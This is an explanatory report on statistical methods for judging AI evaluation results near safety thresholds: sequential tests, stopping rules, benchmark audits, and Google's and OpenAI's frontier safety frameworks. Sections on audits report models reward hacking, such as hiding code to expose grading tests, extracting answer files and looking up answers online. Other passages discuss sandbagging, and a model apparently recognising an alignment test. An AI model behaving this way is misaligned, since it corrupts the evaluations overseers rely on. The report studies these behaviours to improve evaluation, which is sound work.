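Here δ is the total chance of error, such as 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the interval after n items misses the true score with probability at most δₙ. The values of δₙ shrink quickly as n grows, and their sum over all n is exactly δ.

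The price is a much wider interval. The table gives the distance to either side, in points, for a measured score of 78%.

| Items | Ordinary 95% interval | Hoeffding interval, one look only | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

After 200 items, the confidence sequence for the model with 156 correct answers runs from 59% to 97%. If the model kept scoring 78%, it would take about 31,000 items to show that its true score is below 80%. Part of the extra width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes that scores vary as much as possible. Being able to check the results at any time then at least doubles the width.

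### Betting against a score

E-processes produce narrower confidence sequences. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a claim, and it works like the capital of a gambler who bets that the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the model's true score is at least 80%. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets that the true score is 75%. Each correct answer multiplies the capital by 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.25/0.20, or 1.25.

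If the true score is 80%, the average multiplier is 1, and if it is higher, the bets lose money on average. In either case, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem about such games called Ville's inequality. The evaluator can therefore check the capital after every item and declare a clear fail if it reaches $20. To declare a clear pass, the evaluator can run a second e-process that bets against a true score below 80%.

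After 156 correct and 44 wrong answers, the capital is $0.78, so there is no evidence that the model falls short. Even a bet on 78%, the best choice in hindsight, would have raised it to only $1.28. For a model that answers 75% of items correctly, the capital takes roughly 400 items on average to reach $20, which is about as many as a fixed test needs for an 80% chance of a clear result.

A poorly chosen bet can lose money even when the model is below the boundary. If the true score is 78%, a bet on 75% tends to lose over a long test, because every 78 correct and 22 wrong answers together shrink the capital by about 12%. Evaluators can avoid this by adjusting each bet based on the earlier answers, which does not weaken the guarantee. If they do this for every possible score and keep the scores for which the capital has stayed below $20, they get a confidence sequence. In Asiaee's experiments,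 sequences of this kind needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than the Hoeffding version to confirm a claim.

### Does it help to choose the questions?

All the methods so far draw questions at random. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead choose which questions to ask, to try to finish sooner. Their method uses earlier models' results on the same benchmark to predict how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly, then picks questions that should narrow the confidence sequence fastest. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but the intervals then narrow more slowly.

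Researchers simulated benchmarks of 500 questions and counted how many the model had to answer before the confidence interval for its score was narrower than a target width, which ranged from 5 to 15 points. No rule for choosing questions was best on every benchmark, and picking them at random was often competitive. When the interval was calculated with a betting method, one of the more elaborate rules did much worse than random choice, even when given the true probabilities. It rarely selected some questions, which forced the evaluator to make small bets. The rules also saved fewer questions when the new model differed a lot from the earlier ones, which is likely for a new frontier model.

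These results come from synthetic data in a preliminary paper and are about benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They give an evaluator little reason to use anything more complicated than a random order.

Zhou and colleagues studied a different task, in which an auditor looks for weaknesses. Auditors often check only 10 to 50 cases, pick each one in light of the last results, and stop when they have seen enough. The average over such cases can't estimate the system's overall score, because the auditor picked them for being difficult. The method instead tests two opposing claims, each with its own e-process:

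- Every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs meets the required score. Strong evidence against this claim shows that the system has a weakness.
- The auditor's search will settle on a group that falls short within a set budget of cases. Strong evidence against this claim means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The auditor stops when either e-process reaches 20. The auditor can find a weakness at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can reliably pass a system before the auditor has used up the budget.

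This was tested on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using a simulated model that did badly in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases to detect it. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness much more often than those that followed a fixed plan. The fixed plans often passed the faulty model. Those passes were accurate reports of what the audits found, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the model was sound.

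In a test on real data, a system extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a required score of 83%, the system would pass a test of its average agreement despite falling short in some categories. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories and detected this problem with fewer cases than the other methods, except for an auditor that knew the weak categories in advance.

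### Stopping when the estimate is precise

UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation once its score estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes two stopping rules. Under the precision rule, sampling stops when the 97% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is narrower than a chosen width, which was 5 points (±2.5) in the tests. Under the stabilisation rule, sampling stops when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. Both rules apply to repeated runs of one item and to the evaluation as a whole. If neither is met, the evaluation runs to its full length, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

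When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the actual width must be below 1 point. This safeguard exists because a single success can be the most important result of a dangerous-capability test. By a simple calculation, if every trial fails, testing reaches that precision after about 350 independent trials, compared with about 70 without the safeguard. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 70% chance of showing no success in 70 trials and about a 17% chance in 350. The safeguard therefore reduces the risk of missing a rare success but doesn't remove it.

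Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, with about 200 items and ten runs of each. Every evaluation ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The scores at those points differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most. None of the nine success rates was below 1%, so these evaluations did not test the safeguard, which Pilditch checked separately on synthetic data.

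The savings depend heavily on the original plan. For right-or-wrong scoring, they were 59% to 84%, but running each item twice instead of ten times would have saved 80%. Pilditch notes that the savings are smaller for evaluations that were leaner to begin with. The method also needs items in random order, and AISI's evaluation software does not shuffle them by default. If the easy items come first, stopping early will overstate the score.

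### Does precision control pass and fail errors?

A precise estimate can still leave the decision unclear, because the precision rule doesn't take the threshold into account. Suppose the rule stops testing once the interval extends 2.5 points to either side of the score. If the score is 78%, the interval runs from 75.5% to 80.5%, and the result is still too close to call. If the score is 60%, the model has clearly failed long before the estimate is that precise. With independent items, the precision rule takes about 1,800 of them, while Wald's test would end after roughly 25.

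Pilditch draws the same distinction. Precision-based stopping suits estimating how well a model performs, while choosing between fixed alternatives needs a stopping rule based on the evidence for each.

An evaluator could still stop when the interval is narrow and then check whether it contains the boundary. This keeps errors low only if intervals contain the true score as often as their nominal level implies. In Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true population score only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited samples and variation between items.

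The tool's interval leaves out item-sampling noise, which would explain almost all of the shortfall in coverage. The tool averages the success probabilities of the items it has tested, so its interval describes accuracy on the benchmark. In the simulation, item-sampling noise and run-to-run noise contributed equally to the variance of the average. Leaving one out makes the interval too narrow by a factor of √2, so it would contain the population score about 82% of the time. If a release gate concerns similar questions in general, a model just below the boundary could then falsely pass about 10% of the time, instead of the 3% implied by the nominal level.

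Bayesian methods do not remove the problem of repeated looks either. Pilditch cites the principle that a posterior remains valid whatever rule ended the sampling, and it does still summarize the evidence correctly for someone who accepts the prior. But if an evaluator checks after every item and passes the model once the probability of a good enough score reaches 95%, a model just below the boundary gets many chances to pass by luck.

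### When the answer never becomes clear

If a model's true score is exactly at the 80% threshold, a valid 95% confidence sequence will keep containing 80% in at least 95% of tests, however many items the evaluator adds. Wald's test does end, but its verdict is close to a coin toss. Models near the threshold are almost as hard to classify. Mohandas reports the same pattern for invalid answers, where clearly bad cases take only a few samples to reject but those near the limit take many.

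Every sequential test therefore needs a cap on the number of items and a default decision for results that are still unclear at the cap. The best default depends on how much harm a false pass would do compared with a false fail. The table shows how three defaults affect the five-look plan with O'Brien and Fleming's limits and a cap of 1,000 items.

| Decision if the result is still unclear | 78% model passes | 82% model fails |
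|---|---|---|
| Fail | under 1% | about two thirds |
| Pass | about two thirds | under 1% |
| Whichever side of 80% the final score is on | 7% | 5% |

For a dangerous-capability test, failing every unclear result is the cautious choice, though many acceptable models near the boundary will then fail. Deciding by the final score makes wrong passes and wrong failures uncommon for models 2 points from the boundary, but a model with a true score of 79.9% still passes almost half the time. The evaluator should write down the rule for unclear results before testing starts, because someone who chooses it after seeing an unclear score of 80.4% already knows which rule would pass the model.

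## When does a close result need an audit instead of another run?

A close result needs an audit when a plausible fault in the test could reverse the decision. Another run can't correct the fault, because the new run would have the same fault. Suppose a model's true score is 82%, but the answer key marks enough correct answers wrong to lower its expected score to 78%. With a threshold of 80%, the model fails 72% of runs on 200 items and 98% of runs on 2,000. The extra items make the wrong decision more likely, and they also narrow the confidence interval, which makes that decision look better supported.

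CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found faults of this kind in its internal version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to attack a server through one known security flaw. The grader checked only whether the attack had the required effect. GPT-4o was supposed to trap a server in an endless loop, but it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. On several tasks, more than one model found a way around the intended flaw, so further runs would probably have produced more invalid successes.

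### Faults that raise or lower a score

| Fault | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict or impossible items | The grader rejects correct answers, or nobody could solve the task | lower |
| Lenient items | The grader accepts incomplete answers | higher |
| Scoring bugs | The scoring program misreads answers | either |
| Reward hacking | The model exploits the grader or the setup to get credit without doing the task | higher |
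| Contamination | The model saw the answers in training or finds them during the test | higher |
| Refusals | The model declines tasks that it could do | lower |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms | lower |
| Weak scaffold | The software around the model lacks tools or loses information | lower |
| Small budget | The model runs out of tokens, steps or time | lower |

These effects can be large. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several evaluators. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Overly strict limits on numerical answers in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. On a cybersecurity test, installing missing software packages raised performance by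 10%. Token budgets can have an even larger effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites UK AISI tests in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the higher limit.

The direction of the error determines which faults to look for first. At a release gate where a high score is a pass, shortcuts and contamination cause false passes. In a dangerous-capability test, where a low score is a pass, refusals, sandbagging, weak scaffolds and small budgets cause them.

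### When the estimate depends on how cheating counts

METR runs each task six times to measure a model's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and manual checks flag runs that may involve reward hacking. Several people then review the flagged runs and rescore them if necessary. For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking.

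METR (2026) detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it handled such runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
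|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after the evaluator chooses a treatment. The other two estimates lie outside the first interval, so an evaluator who looked only at that interval would badly underestimate the uncertainty. If a safety threshold were 24 hours, the model would be below it under the standard method and above it under the other two. Discarding the runs also left no data for several of the suite's few long tasks.

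METR did not consider any of the three figures robust and relied on other evidence to judge the model's capabilities. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. That is a drawback in a dangerous-capability test, where a lower estimate makes the model more likely to pass by scoring below the threshold. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. To find out, the evaluator has to close the loophole and run those tasks again.

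### How auditors choose which items to check

The way auditors choose items affects which faults they find. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

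- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution need not have, such as a particular function name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. Most of the faults the audit could find make scores too low, because its sample left out problems that o3 passed every time, including any it passed for the wrong reason.

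OpenAI also looked for contamination, which makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced that parameter. A strict test can therefore fail a model that solves the problem properly and pass one that remembers the original solution. An evaluator who corrects only for strict tests or only for contamination could make the comparison between the two models less fair.

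OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both percentages would be higher if any of the 445 unflagged tasks were also broken.

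Models can pass broken tasks, so an evaluator can't correct a score by assuming that the model failed all of them. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests are so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, and models may have guessed or remembered what stricter tests required.

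Kirgis and colleagues audited the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test. They began with tasks that agents almost never solved, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and their instructions to the AI reviewers covered only failed runs. They found faults in 25 tasks, and excluding those raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five runs from 20.8% to 40.0%. The faults they describe, such as answer keys that contradict the airline's written policy, are real obstacles. But a search that starts from failures would miss tasks that agents pass too easily, so 40.0% may be too high.

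### How many items would reverse the decision?

The number of items that would reverse a decision also helps show whether an audit is worthwhile. That number is four for the model with 156 correct answers. A model that passes with 161 would fail if two of those answers had been wrongly accepted.

The next step is to compare this count with the number of scoring errors the test is likely to contain. The table shows the chance that at least four of the model's 44 failures are scoring errors, assuming errors are independent and none of its 156 accepted answers is wrong.

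| Share of failures that are scoring errors | Expected number | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 5% | 2.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 65% |
| 20% | 8.8 | 98% |

If earlier checks of the same grader found errors in 2% of failures, the evaluator can reasonably leave this result unaudited. At 5%, a wrong decision is likely enough to justify reading 44 transcripts. Wrongly accepted answers raise the number of wrongly rejected answers the model needs to reach 160. If 2% of the 156 accepted answers are wrong, or about three, the model needs seven instead of four.

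The same comparison works for a passing result. CAISI checked one run of o4-mini on 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found five that the model had passed by writing code to satisfy the tests without properly fixing the fault. That is 1% of the problems, although CAISI warns that its search may have missed some. At the same rate, a 200-item test would have two invalid passes on average. Two would be enough to reverse a passing result with 161 correct answers, and the chance of at least two is about 60%, so that result needs an audit. Reversing a result with 164 correct answers would take at least five, and the chance of that is about 5%.

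Error rates from one model may not apply to another. CAISI found no such cases for GPT-5, o3 or Claude Opus 4 on the same benchmark, but it caught GPT-5 looking up answers online in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. An evaluator who has no error rate for a model can estimate one by checking a random sample of its transcripts.

### Which transcripts to read

If a share q of the transcripts contain a fault, the chance of finding at least one in m random checks is

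1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

| Share with a fault | 10 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

Twenty random checks would therefore usually miss a problem as rare as o4-mini's invalid passes. The formula slightly understates the chance of finding a fault when the sample is a large part of the test. If four of 200 transcripts have a fault, checking a random 100 finds at least one of the four 94% of the time, while the formula gives 87%. The formula overstates the chance if reviewers overlook faults. If they notice only half of the faults in the transcripts they read, q is effectively half as large.

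CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating, and recommends having language models read the transcripts and people check what the models flag. CAISI began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases the reviewers miss. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task.

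In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest several places where faults are likely: runs that hit a token limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, tasks whose result varies between runs, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reading these first finds faults sooner, but estimating the error rate for the whole test requires a random sample, because the evaluator chose these cases for looking suspicious. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading some transcripts that the automated reviewers did not flag, to find out what those reviewers miss.

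The sample must include passes as well as failures, because checking only the model's 44 failures can raise its score but never lower it. *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, advises reading failed runs in particular. Reading failures is useful for finding bugs, but using it to correct a release-gate score creates the same bias as rerunning only the failures.

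Suppose the evaluator reads all 44 failures and finds five correct answers that the grader rejected. The score rises to 161, a pass. The evaluator then reads a random 40 of the 156 accepted answers and finds one wrong. That rate implies about four wrong acceptances among all 156, so the best estimate of the corrected score is 157, a fail.

One error in 40 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval reaches 13%, so there could be anywhere from one to about 20 wrong acceptances among the 156. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from 141 to 160. Since a score of 160 passes, the evaluator should read the remaining 116 accepted answers before correcting the result.

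Attempts to cheat inflate a score only if they succeed. CAISI found many more attempts than successes. For example, every model it tested on Cybench tried to guess at least one of the secret strings that serve as answers, and every guess was wrong. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend first counting how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. A shortcut that appears only in failed runs may still be a safety concern.

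### Does the decision survive every reasonable scoring rule?

An audit often finds cases that evaluators could reasonably score in more than one way. They can list the acceptable scoring rules before the test, calculate the score under each one, and check whether every rule leads to the same decision.

Suppose an audit of the model with 156 correct answers finds that six of them came from shortcuts and that five of its failures were refusals. The audit also finds that another ten items are broken, and that the model passed two of these and failed eight.

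| Scoring rule | Correct | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally graded | 156 of 200 | 78.0% | fail |
| Drop refusals | 156 of 195 | 80.0% | pass |
| Count shortcuts as failures | 150 of 200 | 75.0% | fail |
| Drop broken items | 154 of 190 | 81.1% | pass |
| Drop broken items, count shortcuts as failures | 148 of 190 | 77.9% | fail |
| Drop broken items, drop shortcuts | 148 of 184 | 80.4% | pass |

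Some of these rules do not fit a release gate, where refusals remain failures and broken items should not count at all. That leaves the last two rows, which differ only in how they treat the six shortcuts. Dropping the shortcuts assumes the model would have done about as well on those items as on the rest, while counting them as failures assumes it could not have solved any of them. CAISI suggests that evaluators discard rule-breaking runs when they are rare and consider automatically marking them as failures when they are common.

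Because these two rules lead to opposite decisions, the audit has not settled the result. The evaluator can close the shortcuts and rerun those six items. The model needs 152 correct answers on the 190 sound items, so it has to solve at least four of the six. The corrected score will be close to 80% either way, so the evaluator also has to allow for chance and may need a full rerun on fresh items.

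Reviewers can also disagree about which items are broken. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 τ-bench tasks as Kirgis and colleagues. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks and Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25, but only 20 tasks were on both lists. Two AI reviewers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged 35 and 33 respectively. An evaluator should calculate the score with each credible list of broken items, and treat the result as unsettled if the decision depends on which list is used.

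### Clear results that need an audit

Chance is very unlikely to explain a result far from the boundary, but a faulty test still could. A model that answers 120 of 200 items correctly (60%) is about seven standard errors below a boundary of 80%, so a rerun is pointless. The model would need 40 more correct answers to pass. If 30% of the items were broken, as OpenAI estimates for SWE-Bench Pro, those 60 items could account for the whole gap.

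An unexpected score is a good reason to audit, whether it falls above or below the threshold. When models did worse than expected on hacking challenges, Dubois and colleagues examined the transcripts and found that some models had refused key steps as too dangerous or stopped partway through. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals because the models phrased them in different ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing early results with published scores, since a large gap may mean that the provider is running a degraded version of the model. Auditing a few clear results at random, as risk-limiting audits do in elections, can catch faults that don't produce unexpected scores.

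In a dangerous-capability test, a very low score may also indicate sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for this by letting it understand that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave if it did not suspect a test.

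## How do developers and evaluators handle results near a safety threshold?

Google and OpenAI have published rules for models that may be close to a dangerous level of capability. The rules rely more on extra safeguards, harder tests and expert review than on repeated runs. One reason is that a high score on a dangerous-capability test is only indirect evidence of danger, and that remains true however precisely reruns measure the score.

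### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a level at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the cyber CCL, for example, if it helps attackers enough to cause severe additional expected harm. No single test measures this directly, so Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL.

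Google can still release a model that reaches an alert threshold. It first assesses how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with internal and outside experts as needed. It then draws up a response plan, which usually centres on security measures that make it harder to steal the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and deployment measures, such as monitoring, that make it harder to misuse the model.

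The gap between the alert threshold and the critical capability level (CCL) is a safety buffer. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, but reassesses later versions only if they are materially more capable. Without a buffer, a model could be just below the CCL at one assessment and past it before the next.

The buffer therefore depends on how fast models improve and how often they are assessed, whatever the length of the test. Suppose a CCL corresponds to a score of 50% on a 200-item test, scores rise by 2 points a month, and assessments are six months apart. The buffer must then be 12 points, so the alert threshold is 38%. With 2,000 items, the standard error would fall from 3.4 points to 1.1, but the buffer would still need to be 12 points. Assessing models every three months would reduce it to 6 points.

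A buffer sized only for progress does not account for chance variation in scores. In this example, a model with a true score of 40% should set off the alert, but it would score below the 38% alert level about one time in four. To catch a model with a true score of 38% about 95% of the time, the evaluator would have to set the alert at 65 correct answers instead of 76. This extra margin of 11 answers, added to the buffer, is called a guard band.

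According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google includes a safety margin when deciding whether a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), to account for the limits of its threat modelling and tests. If the evidence can't exclude the possibility that the model has reached the CCL, Google labels it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

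### The Gemini 3 Pro cyber result

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard challenges meant for security professionals. Each covers one bottleneck in an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The model solved 11, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. This put it above the alert threshold for cyber capabilities, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached.

Repeating those 12 challenges would not have shown whether the model had reached the CCL, because the CCL concerns whole attacks and each challenge tests a single step. Google had prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish. In one, the attacker might have to scout a target, break in, map the network and break into a second system. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 end to end. Google concluded that the model was past the alert threshold but below the CCL, and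 continued to apply safeguards.

Thirteen challenges are a small sample, so a model able to solve 20% of all such attacks would fail all 13 about 5% of the time. The result also depends on the number of attempts, because Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. It makes between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving a challenge in 200 attempts but only a 10% chance in 10. Comparing 11 solved challenges with six is therefore fair only if the models had similar numbers of attempts.

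Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges, two of them through an unintended shortcut. Experts read the transcripts and judged that it could probably have solved both in the intended way, so Google counted them as solved. This is the cautious choice in a dangerous-capability test. METR's standard method, by contrast, counts cheating as failure. Without those two challenges, the model would have scored 9 out of 12, still higher than the earlier models.

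### Can a developer move an alert threshold after reaching it?

Under the 2026 framework, Google's response to an alert can include updating the alert threshold. A developer could abuse such a rule by raising the threshold every time a model reached it. Google allows the update only if the risks from the model remain acceptable and its capabilities remain distant from the CCL.

Updates should be allowed because once a model solves 11 of 12 challenges, the set has almost no room left to measure further progress. Every later model is likely to set off the alert, whether or not it is closer to the CCL. A new threshold on a harder set of challenges would make the alert informative again.

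However, the two conditions offer limited protection because Google does not define "distant" or "acceptable" numerically and judges both after seeing the result. It also acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

A change of method has already affected one alert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical capability level (CCL), but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google then revised its framework, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new version, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on a test about DNA cloning.

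Google describes the revised method as better calibrated to real-world harm and kept safeguards as a precaution. The change may well have been justified, but readers can't tell from the two verdicts alone how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the method. Developers could make this clear by reporting how the first model evaluated after a change compares with both the old and new thresholds.

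The 2026 framework also adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for significant but not severe harm. A model just below a CCL may already have reached a tracked level and have some safeguards as a result, in which case it matters less whether the model has reached the CCL.

### OpenAI's two stages of testing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as biological attacks with known agents, and a Critical capability creates a new kind of risk. To check whether a model has reached either level, OpenAI first runs "scalable evaluations", automated tests that it can repeat for frequent releases. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached one of these levels.

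The second stage is a "deep dive", which collects slower and more expensive evidence. It can include laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations, and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

When a model scores above the indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it has not, or recommend a deep dive if it needs more evidence. The group keeps this discretion even if the automated tests suggest that a model may be close to Critical. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

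This discretion lets the group account for flaws in a test, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a close result should have led to more testing. OpenAI could, for example, require at least a deep dive for every score within a guard band of the indicative threshold, and still let the group order others.

In a two-stage system, the first stage should err towards flagging too many models, because the second stage can correct a false alarm but can't correct a miss if the model never gets there. OpenAI's first stage fits this principle. OpenAI tests versions of the model that almost never refuse, with the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might achieve. It also plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. These can reveal misses if they include models that the tests did not flag.

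### When a developer cannot rule out a dangerous level

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as crossing a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under this approach, an unclear result counts as a fail by default, and the developer adds safeguards.

The policy makes sense because many tests can help rule out a danger but can't establish it. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help someone make a biological weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model could, since an attacker also needs skills that the test leaves out. As models improve, their scores become too high to clearly rule out the danger long before any evidence clearly establishes it.

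OpenAI can still release a High model if it has sufficient safeguards and security, but its 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Treating an unclear result as High may therefore add weeks of work, while treating it as Critical could stop a project. Missing a Critical capability would also do more harm than missing a High one, so the two levels may need different policies.

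Precautionary classification can also hide weak testing. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a success rate above 20% but makes only ten attempts. Even if all ten fail, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, so every model would get the precautionary label, whatever its capabilities, because the test was too small. Developers should therefore report whether they found evidence of a dangerous capability or only failed to rule one out, as Google does with its separate label.

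### Uplift trials with a middle band

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. When assessing Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial compared novices who used language models for biological laboratory work with novices who had only the internet. It included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. Such trials are slow, so their results are often for an older model.

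A trial can have two boundaries instead of one, with uplift below the lower boundary counting as minor and uplift above the upper one counting as serious. Suppose the boundaries are two and five times the control group's success rate. If five of 20 people succeed without the model and 12 of 20 succeed with it, the uplift is 2.4 times, which is between the two boundaries.

The usual 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 1.0 to 5.6, so the trial is compatible with minor, intermediate or serious uplift. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 1.8 to 3.1, which would rule out serious uplift but not distinguish minor from intermediate uplift.

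A middle band therefore needs its own consequence, such as stronger safeguards and a larger study, set before the trial. Otherwise the developer decides what an intermediate result means after seeing it. The evaluator should also apply the bands to the whole interval. In the smaller trial, an evaluator who looked only at the estimate of 2.4 would wrongly conclude that serious uplift had been ruled out.

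### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2) in January 2026. The draft gives voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests and was open for comment until the end of March.

According to a comment from Princeton University researchers, NIST's draft separates variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of items. NIST cautions that the statistics may leave out other sources of variation, such as prompt wording, and recommends qualifying claims about the results. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can significantly overestimate or underestimate an agent's performance.

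In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks outside evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per item and, where possible, use a power calculation to choose the number of items. Evaluators who find a fault should document it and assess whether to rerun the affected parts, but the advice doesn't cover rerunning a test because its score is close to a threshold. The network also leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of agents and uplift trials. Agent tests and uplift trials are often the ones that matter most near a safety threshold.

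The network's advice on splitting a test can make close results more common. To prevent evaluators from fitting their prompts to the test, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune the setup and only the rest for the final score, which leaves 40 to 60 items of a 200-item test for scoring. With 50 items and a boundary of 80%, every score from 70% to 90% is too close to call, compared with 74.5% to 85.5% for all 200. An evaluator who follows this advice may therefore need a larger test. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test does not need such a large share for tuning.

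It also asks evaluators to label each run as a debugging, development or final run. Labeling runs before they start makes it harder to present a lucky trial run as the final result.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires test results to be sound under the test conditions, hold outside them, and be reproducible. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the Code, OpenAI promises to use "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI gives the example of treating unclear results with precaution, without setting a number of points.

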